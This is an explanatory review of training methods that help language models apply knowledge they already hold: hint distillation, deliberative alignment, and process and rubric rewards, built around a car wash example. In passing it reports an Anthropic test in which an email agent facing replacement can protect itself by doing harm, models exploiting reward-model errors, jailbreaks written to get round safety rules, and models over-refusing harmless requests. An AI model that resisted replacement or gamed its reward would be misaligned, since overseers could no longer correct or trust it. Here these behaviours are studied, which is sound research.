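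With one biography per person, a probe could almost never predict someone's employer from the model's internal state until just before the employer's name. The model seemed to have learned the employer as what follows a certain birth date, birthplace and university, not as a fact about the person. With five varied biographies, a probe could read nearly all six facts from the model's state right after the person's name. A question such as where Anya Forger worked gives only the name, so it helps to have the facts stored with the name. The model trained on single biographies had what psychologists call a structure deficit in people, and training on varied biographies corrected it.

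Question practice also worked if it came early enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. They compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model first learned from the questions and only later connected the biographies to them. The practice questions had the same six forms as the test questions.

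Varied biographies of a few "celebrities" also improved answers about people who had only one biography each. They did not help with other uses of the facts, such as comparing two people's subjects without first writing the subjects out.

### Text that requires the fact

Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) that plain statements mainly teach a model which words appear together. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B on ten wordings of each of 40 invented facts, including that Copperton is the capital city of Andoria. The model then gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

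Their alternative is text that implies the fact, as in the example of the coloured cities. Copperton appears with Andoria no more often than the other cities do, so word association doesn't help. To predict the last word, the model has to identify the capital and find its colour. The table shows LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy after each kind of training.

| Test | Plain statements | Implied relations |
|---|---|---|
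| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect reasoning | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Direct questions would not have shown any difference. The last row is striking because models in other experiments could barely combine invented facts without writing out the steps. The researchers also tested real facts recently added to Wikipedia. Accuracy on questions that required several facts was 61.3% after training on ordinary text and 74.6% after training on implied relations. This advantage is smaller than the one for invented facts but still considerable.

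The benefit seems to extend to new uses of the material but to weaken as they become less like the practice in the training text. Two-step questions, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, are close to that practice. The text had already made the model silently identify that capital and recall something about it, so only the last step is new. Indirect questions, such as whether the famous animal of Copperton or that of Northbridge runs faster, are less similar. Performance improved by 54 percentage points on the two-step questions and 19 on the indirect ones. With Google's Gemma 7B, the gains were 45 and 13 points. Every question named the city or country and came after five solved examples, so the model didn't have to identify the fact as relevant.

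Zhang, Li and Wu also found a way to improve training on plain statements without rewriting them. They think a model quickly reaches a low error through word association, which leaves little error to drive further learning. In their experiments, the word associations were mostly in the middle layers, and the more usable form of the facts was in the lowest third of the layers. So they trained the model once, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their original weights, and trained it again on the same text. This raised two-step accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%. Like layer-wise self-distillation, the method needs no examples that combine facts, but it helped much less than changing the text.

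### Study notes written by a model

Text that spells out implied relations is easy to produce from a list of facts but hard to produce from an ordinary book. EntiGraph, a method from *Synthetic continued pretraining* by Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), has a language model list the entities in a book, such as people, places and ideas, then write passages about how they relate to each other. The version in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) covers every pair of entities and some groups of three. It turned 265 articles and books, containing 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of training text.

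A text with $n$ entities has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of them, so fifty entities give 1,225 pairs. Working through these pairs rehearses the connections within a book thoroughly, but a fact that goes unused in everyday life usually needs connecting to something that isn't among the book's entities, such as what a user is planning.

Active Reading lets the model choose how to study. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) asked a model to propose ways of studying each document, such as making a timeline of a historical period, and then carry them out. In one version, they also told it what kind of test to expect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the text this produced and compared the method with other ways of producing about four billion words of training text. The table shows accuracy on obscure facts from Wikipedia and on FinanceBench, a set of questions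 about companies' financial reports.

| Training | Wikipedia facts | FinanceBench, finding facts | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original text, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Practice questions | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
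| None, but documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

Lin and colleagues left EntiGraph out of the comparison because it had done worse than practice questions in earlier results, though they note that it generalised better. This omission is unfortunate, because a method that is worse at direct questions but better at other uses is especially relevant to the study of inert knowledge.

The researchers attribute Active Reading's advantage to variety, since its texts repeated each other less. Coverage of the answers doesn't explain the advantage. In a sample of 100 Wikipedia questions, the practice questions covered slightly more of the answers than the other kinds of text but produced lower scores. Surprisingly, the 8B model learned better from its own study notes than from those of a 70B model, scoring 66.3% against 62.3%. The researchers suggest that a model may learn best from text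 close to its own level.

But all the methods rehearsed most of the answers at least once, so the Wikipedia questions test recall of rehearsed facts. FinanceBench partly tests more than recall, since some of its questions require reasoning about the facts. Active Reading reached 78% of the score obtained with the documents in the prompt when the task was to find a fact, but only 60% over all the questions. Even well-learned facts were less useful to the model than facts in its prompt, especially when a question required reasoning about them.

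### Questions and consequences

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested whether models could work out what a piece of news implies. They wrote 75 invented news items with five multiple-choice questions each. One item defines a new operation, "addiplication", as $(x+y)\cdot y$. To answer one of its questions, a model has to calculate the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is $(3+4)\cdot 4 = 28$.

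*System-2 fine-tuning* takes its name from the psychological term for slow, deliberate thinking. The model writes its own training text about a piece of news in one of three forms: paraphrases, implications, or questions with answers. For the third form, the model writes questions with the news in the prompt, then answers them in a separate conversation that also contains the news. Training uses the questions and answers but leaves the news out, so the model has to learn to answer without it.

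Questions worked best of the three methods, and paraphrases helped very little. In the larger Qwen 2.5 models, questions raised scores on mathematics and programming nearly to the level reached when the news was in the prompt. The gains were smaller for news about discoveries, sporting records and world events.

Rehearsal may explain this pattern. A model can practise addiplication on any number of examples, and the test then uses the same calculation with different numbers. The consequences of a discovery are harder to anticipate. In one item, an astrophysicist finds an alien signal in Morse code, and one test question is whether we are alone in the universe. It doesn't mention the astrophysicist or the signal, so the model has to recognise that the news is relevant.

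One of the four answer options mentions the Morse code signals, which is a strong hint, so the question doesn't really test spontaneous application. Removing the options and scoring whether the model brings up the signals would measure spontaneous application, which most other tests in this area miss.

Park and colleagues also found that when they kept the news at the start of each training example, the model learned almost nothing from the questions and answers that followed. They call this *contextual shadowing*. The model can already predict the answer from the news in its context, so training changes its weights very little. The same could happen when a model trains on textbooks, many of which define an idea and then apply it in the same chapter.

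Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that training on rewritten documents went better when they split the documents into separate sentences. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence if the preceding ones make it predictable. This might also explain why GPT-4o mini's tailored instructions had so little effect in Choi and colleagues' experiment. One of them mentioned potassium channels and resistance to chemotherapy before the model reached the passage about them, whereas a general instruction reveals nothing about the text. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

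### Why the prompt is more flexible, and how to borrow from it

Several of these methods rely on models using information in a prompt better than information learned by fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues studied this difference with an invented world of 110 categories, organised like real animals and objects but with nonsense names. For example, the training text might state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, just as dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. The researchers then test whether the model concludes that gruds are rony.

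When both sentences are in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash can connect them to answer a question. Fine-tuning only rewards it for predicting each sentence, which doesn't require drawing the conclusion. The data imply the conclusion in both cases, but it still has to be inferred. Lampinen and colleagues connect this to learning by thinking, in which a person gains no new information but makes existing information easier to use.

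Their remedy is to do this work before training. They gave the model a document along with the rest of the training set, asked it to write out all the consequences it could, and added these to the training data. The fine-tuned model now did much better on reversals and on conclusions that combine two facts, and it often outperformed the model with the documents in its prompt. A smaller Gemini model also benefited, even though on some of these tests it did worse with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

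The test conclusions are the kind the model had written out, so some of the gain probably came from training on the answers. The method is still useful, because nobody had to know the test questions in advance, but it can prepare a model only for consequences the model wrote out. The hardest test covered categories for which the training text gave only one fact, the larger group they belonged to. Scores on it stayed low with every method, including putting the documents in the prompt.

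A smaller experiment in the same paper taught the model a procedure instead of facts. The model learned to transform mathematical expressions using made-up rules that resemble differentiation. With eight training examples, it did better if each answer began by naming the type of problem, such as an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric one. Putting the same sentence after the answer didn't help, and neither did random remarks about mathematics. The benefit therefore probably came from naming the type before starting work, as a model might when thinking before it answers, rather than from storing the rules differently.

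### What people practise

Unlike the riddle experiments with people, most of these studies don't measure unprompted use. They test whether a model can recall a fact when asked, or combine facts named in the question. The progress they show on these tasks may be large, but they don't show whether the model would notice more often that a fact applies.

The closest parallel to problem-first teaching is Allen-Zhu and Li's training on questions and biographies mixed together, which worked far better than giving the same questions after the biographies. The resemblance is limited because the model only had to answer the same six questions about different people, whereas the students who analysed data before a lecture later predicted the results of a new experiment.

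Comparison has even less of a counterpart in model training. Students who compared the fortress and the fire learned what the two problems had in common, and this helped them to recognise a third. EntiGraph links entities within a text, and one of Choi and colleagues' instructions asks for a comparison, but the model never writes it. To imitate the human training, a model could read about a car that has to be at a car wash and a boat that has to be at a repair dock, and write down what the two cases share. Training on that description, without the cases, and then testing the model on a piano and its tuner would show whether it had learned something more general than two facts about vehicles. The piano is a good test because it also has to be present for the work, but the tuner should travel to it.

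## Training a model to answer as if it had been given the hint

A good prompt can help a model notice a requirement it would otherwise miss, but the benefit may disappear when the prompt gets longer. Jo tested the car wash question with a template that has the model state the situation, task, action and result. In every successful attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the task as getting the car there, while in the failed attempts its description was about the person. The model answered correctly 17 times out of 20 with the template, but only 6 times out of 20 when the template was replaced with facts about the user, including that her car was in the driveway.

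In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the longer prompt cut the template's success from 100% to 30% or less. That prompt came from an interview coaching product, has more than 60 lines, and tells the model to lead with specifics. In a separate trial, the model began "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, concluded that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo attributes the drop to answering first. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the prompt's length and content together and used only one question.

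A more specific hint would probably be more reliable, but the user can't supply it, because someone who knew to mention that the car has to be there wouldn't need to ask. A developer preparing training questions knows what each one requires, so they can use hints during training that users will never have to write.

### Removing the hint before training

*Hint distillation* trains a model to answer without a hint as it answers with one. The simplest version has three steps:

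1. Put a hint $h$ in front of a question $x$ and have the model write an answer $y$.
2. Delete the hint.
3. Fine-tune the model to give $y$ in response to $x$ alone.

The model that sees the hint is called the *teacher* and the one in training the *student*, although they usually start as the same model. If $P_0$ is the teacher and $P_\theta$ the student, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that achieve

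$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_0(y \mid x,h)}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose the hint is to check what has to be at the destination. Given this hint, the model answers the car wash question with "The car has to be there, so drive." Training then makes that answer more likely when the model is given only the question. If the answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.60, its log probability rises from −3.9 to −0.5. A developer doesn't have to write the correct answer, but may want to discard bad answers from the model.

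One weakness is that the student only studies answers that started well. Left to itself, it might begin with "It's only 50 metres", and nothing in its training shows how to continue sensibly from there. The alternative is *on-policy* training, in which the student learns from its own unhinted attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads the hint, the question and the student's words, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the difference between the two:

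$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P_0(\cdot \mid h,x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the student writes "It's only 50 metres, so walk." After "so", it gave "walk" a probability of 0.9 and "drive" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence at that point is

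$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15,$$

and training lowers it by moving the student towards "drive". The same happens at the first word, where the teacher may prefer to begin with the car. When the teacher is the same model with extra information, researchers call the method *on-policy self-distillation*.

### From chat manners to new facts

This kind of training began as a way to save space in the prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues made models behave like a helpful assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations in the prompt. To avoid including these every time, they trained the models to predict ordinary text as if the conversations came before it, and named this *context distillation*. On many of their tests it worked about as well as the prompt. People comparing the two versions preferred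 the prompted one about 53% of the time, so distillation may have made the models slightly worse.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) treated the method as a way to learn. The student was given only the raw input for ten language tasks, without instructions. Distillation raised its score on a measure of overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7, closing about three quarters of the gap with the teacher, which had the instructions and scored 43.4.

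They also distilled written reasoning. A small model had learned to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out the steps. They then trained it on its own final answers with the steps removed, and its accuracy without steps rose from 0 to 95%. In a larger model, the same training raised accuracy on direct addition only from 1% to 17%, but accuracy on simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have altogether, also rose from 17% to 30%. This is modest evidence that what a model learns this way can transfer to tasks it wasn't trained on.

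Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions of the method in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. They distilled a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for the medical questions and hate speech detection. For the two puzzle games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, they distilled advice the model had written for itself after earlier attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or games won.

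| Task and model | No prompt | With the prompt | Supervised distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Hate speech, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Hate speech, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
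| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

On-policy training usually did slightly better than supervised training. Out of 128 test games per puzzle, the model trained this way won four more in Frozen Lake and three more in Sokoban. On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. After a model was trained to answer as if given the hate speech prompt, its medical score was about 4 points higher with on-policy training than with supervised training. But the teacher had to stay fixed. When it changed along with the student, success at Sokoban fell from 53.9% to 18.8%.

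Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used the method to teach Qwen2.5-7B facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have known about. They tested it with both direct questions about a disaster and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Training | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
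|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| None, but the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions come closer to testing spontaneous application than most tests of newly learned facts, because they don't name the earthquake or flood the model has to recall. Still, a question about humanitarian aid is a fairly clear cue to recall disasters.

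The method needs a model that makes good use of its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation scored lower than supervised training with a 3B model, but 4 points higher with a 7B model and 7 points higher with a 14B model. It also needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training.

### Is it the hint that the model learns?

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the distilled models beat the model that still had the prompt. Training that only copied the prompt's effect should at best have matched the prompted model. Ye and colleagues suggest that the student benefited from the extra problems it saw in training for the puzzle games and a set of mathematics problems. Practice may explain some of the other gains too, since a small model that goes from 31% to 83% on a classification task has perhaps also learned what kind of answer is expected.

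Several papers from late 2026 examine this in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where the teacher's extra information is usually a worked solution. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) compares training with and without these solutions, and reports that changing the attempts the student trains on can reverse the transfer. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compares giving the teacher correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, and concludes that verified solutions are unnecessary. According to *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), the extra information acts as a switch that turns on thinking.

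This could still help with inert knowledge, since a model that already knows cars have to be at car washes may only need a push to think. But an improvement after hint distillation doesn't show that the model learned what the hint was about. To check this, an experimenter would have to repeat the training with an irrelevant hint, much as Choi and colleagues did with misleading study instructions.

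### Deliberative alignment

The best-known large-scale use of the idea concerns safety rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, such as o1, which think before they answer:

1. Train a model to be helpful, with no safety-related data.
2. Put the written rules relevant to a request in the prompt, and have the model think about them and answer.
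3. Filter the results with a second model that can read the rules.
4. Remove the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the thinking and the answer.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores new answers against the rules.

Snell and colleagues had removed the reasoning from the addition examples, but OpenAI kept it. The reasoning refers to the rules, so a model that learns to reproduce it also learns to recall the relevant rule when no hint is given.

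In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask how to pay for a pornography website without the police being able to trace the payment. The model decodes the message, recalls that it shouldn't help people break the law, notices that this rule applies, and refuses, even though the request doesn't mention the rule. This is one chosen example, but it shows the behaviour that hint distillation is supposed to produce.

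OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 had the best combination of refusing *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get round a model's rules) and answering harmless requests that only look dangerous. Measuring both matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the jailbreaks. OpenAI also reports that the training carried over well to unfamiliar safety situations.

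These comparisons don't isolate the training method, because o1 differs from the other models in many ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that o1 scored only about 95% on one benchmark, so even ordinary refusals were not fully solved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that people had designed the jailbreaks to defeat models without this training, and new ones might target the model's thinking.

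Experiments that remove one part of a method at a time, called *ablations*, are more informative, and smaller projects have run some on related methods. *STAR-S* (2026) trains models in repeated rounds on their own reasoning about safety rules. The models became less safe without the hints that prompted this reasoning. Removing the general rules hardly affected safety but made the models refuse more harmless requests, which suggests that the content of the rules affects how selectively the models refuse.

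*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) questions whether a model should rely on remembered rules at all. Its method trains models to look up the rules when they seem necessary. For comparison, the researchers rewrote the training examples so that the model appealed to "my safety guidelines" without looking anything up. Models trained on these examples balanced safety and usefulness less well. A reference to a rule may therefore be less useful than the rule itself, at least in those models. The training may also leave older habits in place, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to their base model.

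### Learning the wrong thing from a hint

A student model learns the teacher's phrasing as well as its answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text to refer to. They could suppress this by ignoring the first few tokens during training, which they call a heuristic fix. A model trained on car wash hints might similarly learn to say that it is checking what has to be at the car wash, but still recommend walking there.

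Training on final answers alone avoids this but can cause a different error. If the answer to every training question is "drive", the student can learn to prefer driving without learning why. Snell and colleagues saw a similar shortcut when they trained a model to perform one of four tasks depending on a number in the prompt. At first, each number appeared only with inputs for its own task. The model scored 68% when given the right number and 61% on the same task when given the wrong one, so it was mostly ignoring the number and inferring the task from the text. When the researchers mixed the inputs, the model scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

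The equivalent precaution for hidden requirements is to include cases where the requirement doesn't apply, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. This fails if the hint makes the teacher apply the requirement in those cases too, because a student that matched the teacher perfectly would make the same mistakes. One instruction that Li and colleagues tested made DeepSeek R1 much less selective, and distilling it would train the student to be less selective even without the instruction. Developers should therefore choose hints based on how selective the teacher is when given them.

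A hint can also give the teacher a fact that the student doesn't have. The student then learns to state things it has no basis for, which is likely to make it invent facts. Hint distillation suits inert knowledge better than missing knowledge, so it makes sense to check first that the model can produce the fact when asked.

Finally, the method may not be strong enough to create a new habit. Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble using it to turn a model that answers immediately into one that writes out its thinking, though it was much better at preserving existing thinking. When they trained a thinking model on medical answers that contained no reasoning, supervised training lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by about 30%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

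### A test that would settle it

The main question is whether training on some kinds of hidden requirement makes a model notice other kinds. A developer could test this using Li and colleagues' five families of requirements. They could distil hints for four families, using pairs in which the requirement does and doesn't apply, and leave out the family in which an object has to be present. They would then test the model on pairs from that family, with no hint. Repeating this with each family left out in turn would show whether the result depended on one of them.

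Two more copies of the model would serve as controls. One would train on its own unhinted answers to the same questions, to measure the effect of practice, and the other on answers produced with an irrelevant hint. The useful measure is the difference in selectivity on the untrained family:

$$\Delta S = S_{\text{relevant hint}} - S_{\text{control}}.$$

Suppose a control acts on the requirement in 70% of the cases where it applies and 20% of those where it doesn't, so its selectivity is $S = 0.50$. After training, two models might both act on it in 95% of the cases where it applies, and so have the same ordinary accuracy. If one had only become more likely to recommend driving, it might also do so in 60% of the cases where the requirement doesn't apply, for a selectivity of 0.35. If the other had learned to check whether the requirement applies, that rate might be 15%, for a selectivity of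 0.80.

Varying the goal and the distance separately would also help. Li and colleagues found that hiding or neutralising the distance moved all seven of their open models towards driving, while changes to the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The goal should matter more in a model that had learned to check. The questions should also appear inside a long, busy prompt, because Jo's template failed there.

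No published study appears to have run this test. The closest is a company experiment by Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), *Dense, on-policy, or both?*. The researchers gave the teacher model principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, including principles about honesty. The student, Qwen3-4B, never saw them and trained only on questions about violence, privacy and similar dangers. The researchers then tested it on 50 nonsense questions from unrelated fields. One asks how to reorganise code review when developers accept 100% of an AI tool's code suggestions, on the assumption that the current rate of 64% will keep rising.

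After on-policy self-distillation, the model rejected clearly more of the nonsense questions and scored level with Gemini 3 Pro. Neither supervised training on the teacher's answers, with the same principles, nor reinforcement learning with a judge that scored whole answers brought any improvement. The self-distilled model still answered 50 other questions that the researchers had rewritten to make sense, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

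This is encouraging, because the training questions were so unlike the test. But the researchers didn't match the sensible questions to the nonsense ones, so they could have missed subtler over-application. They also didn't try an irrelevant text in place of the principles. Practice at resisting dangerous requests might have made the model readier to object in general, and Kirkby and O'Neill say they can't tell whether it learned anything like a principle.

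Even their test presents the model with one suspicious question at a time. Anthropic has designed a harder test for models trained on a written specification and ordinary conversations. The model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced, which gives it an opportunity to protect itself by doing harm. Nobody points out the problem, so the model has to notice it while doing other work. In a comparable test for hidden requirements, a user would list the car wash among the day's errands and ask for the quickest route on foot.

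## Rewarding steps of reasoning

Unlike hint distillation, which trains a model to copy the answer it gives when it has a hint, reinforcement learning gives the model only a score. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This can help with inert knowledge only if the score is lower when the model leaves the knowledge out.

*Outcome supervision* scores only the final answer, while *process supervision* also scores each step of the reasoning. On the car wash question, an outcome score depends only on whether the model recommends driving. A process score also depends on the reasoning it writes before the recommendation.

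### Scoring a solution step by step

People can't read every attempt in a large training run, so researchers collect some human judgements and train a *reward model* to predict the rest. A *process reward model* estimates the probability $p_t$ that each step $t$ of a solution is correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiplied these probabilities to estimate how likely it is that all $T$ steps are correct:

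$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

Suppose a taxi charges 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilometre, and the question is what a 5-kilometre trip costs. One solution has three steps: the distance costs 10 euros, adding the fixed charge makes 13, so the trip costs 13 euros. Another starts the same way but subtracts the fixed charge and ends with 7 euros. A process reward model might score them as

$$0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.98 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \approx 0.005.$$

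The separate probabilities also show that the second solution went wrong at its second step.

Researchers can use such scores to pick the best of many solutions or as rewards in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses $\log p_t$ as the reward for each step. The sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the product above, so the sum and the product rank solutions in the same order.

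### Results in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school word problems, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. Each version then attempted each problem 96 times, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among the attempts. The last column of the table shows how often solutions with a correct final answer contained a mistake in their reasoning.

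| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on final answers led to more right answers with bad reasoning. In one problem about face masks, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct total. The size of the difference is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

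Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and much more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4. When a process reward model trained on these labels chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, but smaller experiments with identical solutions also favoured process supervision. The researchers used the reward model only to choose between solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. They left open whether the advantage extends beyond mathematics.

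The method has since spread to some other fields. *BioPRM* (2026), for example, judges each step of a laboratory protocol. But *PRO-Step* (2026), which applies the method to answers based on retrieved documents, still describes the research as concentrated on formal reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on a process reward model as the main reward, because a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, for example by writing steps that look sound even though its reasoning hasn't improved.

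### An omission has no step of its own

Suppose a model answers the car wash question in three steps: 50 metres is short, walking is quick, so walk. The first two steps are true. A grader that accounts for the car having to be at the car wash might give the steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05, while one that doesn't might give 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. Their scores differ only on the conclusion, and checking the final answer would have found the same error.

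The rules for human labellers lead to the same result. Uesato and colleagues told their labellers to mark the first step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. "Walking is quick" fits neither description, since the model could still go on to write that the car has to be there. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process supervision to many subjects, counts a step as good even if it leads in the wrong direction, as long as the approach is logical. *AutoPRM* (2024) includes questions that need common sense, but its labellers also looked for the first significant error. Moving beyond mathematics therefore does not solve the problem if steps are still labelled by the same criteria.

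Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision succeeds in large part because it shows exactly where a solution went wrong. This advantage mostly disappears when the model omits a needed step, because process supervision grades only the steps the model wrote.

Multiplying the probabilities can even penalise a more complete answer. If the model adds a correct step and the grader gives it a probability of 0.95, the score falls by 5%. A grader that takes the car into account will lower the score of "so walk" by far more than this, but with one that doesn't, the model scores slightly higher by leaving the step out.

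Labels based on consequences can catch the problem earlier. Some projects avoid human labelling by having a model continue a partial solution many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) credits Math-Shepherd with automating step labels this way. Suppose 40 of 100 continuations recommend driving when they start from the question alone, but only 5 of 100 do after the step "walking is quick". That step would get a low label even though it is true. The label would discourage the model from fixing on the distance, but it wouldn't identify what the model had missed.

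Reward models also find omissions hard to detect when the labels do cover them, and they can't penalise an omission they don't detect. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct mathematical solutions so that a necessary condition or assumption was missing. On a scale where 100 is perfect, open process reward models averaged 54.4 on these solutions, against 81.6 for people. The models did somewhat better on false or inconsistent statements, averaging 60.0. These models are now old, and the results may not apply to omissions outside mathematics.

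### Checking for what is missing

In a completeness check, the grader looks for anything missing. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) includes one for doctors' notes. In its example, the note's plan for a patient with neck strain leaves out an MRI scan, and the note gets a completeness score of only 0.11. Checking a clinical note is easier than checking an answer to the car wash question, because the note can be compared with the known contents of a particular consultation. On the car wash question, the grader has to think of the requirement on its own.

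Asking the grader what is missing at least gives it a hint that the model in training never sees. If the grader knows about the car but would not have thought of it unprompted, that hint may be enough. The method then resembles hint distillation, except that the hint is in the scoring instead of the teacher's prompt.

A reward for completeness can also teach a model to mention everything. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to criticise answers and rewarded for the share of human criticisms it reproduced. It learned to produce far too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark performance. A model trained this way on hidden requirements might mention the car, the opening hours, the weather and the price without becoming any less likely to recommend walking.

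A more precise method is to write down in advance what a good answer must contain. Such a list is called a *rubric*. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own weighted criteria and treats a simple check of the final answer as a rubric with one criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, a basic version of the reward is

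$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

In the car wash example, a developer might give a weight of 3 to recognising that the car has to be there and 1 to recommending driving. "Walking is quick, so walk" would then score 0, "Driving is more comfortable, so drive" would score 0.25, and "The car has to be there, so drive" would score 1. The table compares this scheme with the others.

| What the grader checks | "Walking is quick, so walk" | "Driving is more comfortable, so drive" | "The car has to be there, so drive" |
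|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Each step | Fails at the conclusion | Probably passes | Passes |
| Completeness | Fails if the grader thinks of the car | Fails if the grader thinks of the car | Passes |
| Rubric | Fails | Mostly fails | Passes |

The middle answer shows why a rubric could help. Its reasoning leads to the right choice here, but a model that reasons this way would also recommend driving to buy a gift card.

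Researchers mainly use rubrics where no automatic check of the answer exists. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one project found that combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than either alone. Another used rubrics to penalise unsound steps behind correct mathematical answers. Similarly, in the last stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the grader uses safety rules that the model can't see.

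But whoever writes a rubric has to notice the requirements first, and training is useful only if the model then notices requirements that nobody listed. The version of a question where the requirement doesn't apply also needs its own rubric. Otherwise the grader may penalise correct answers, as GPT-5.4 did when its instructions mentioned the requirement, and the reward would train the model to apply the requirement where it isn't relevant.

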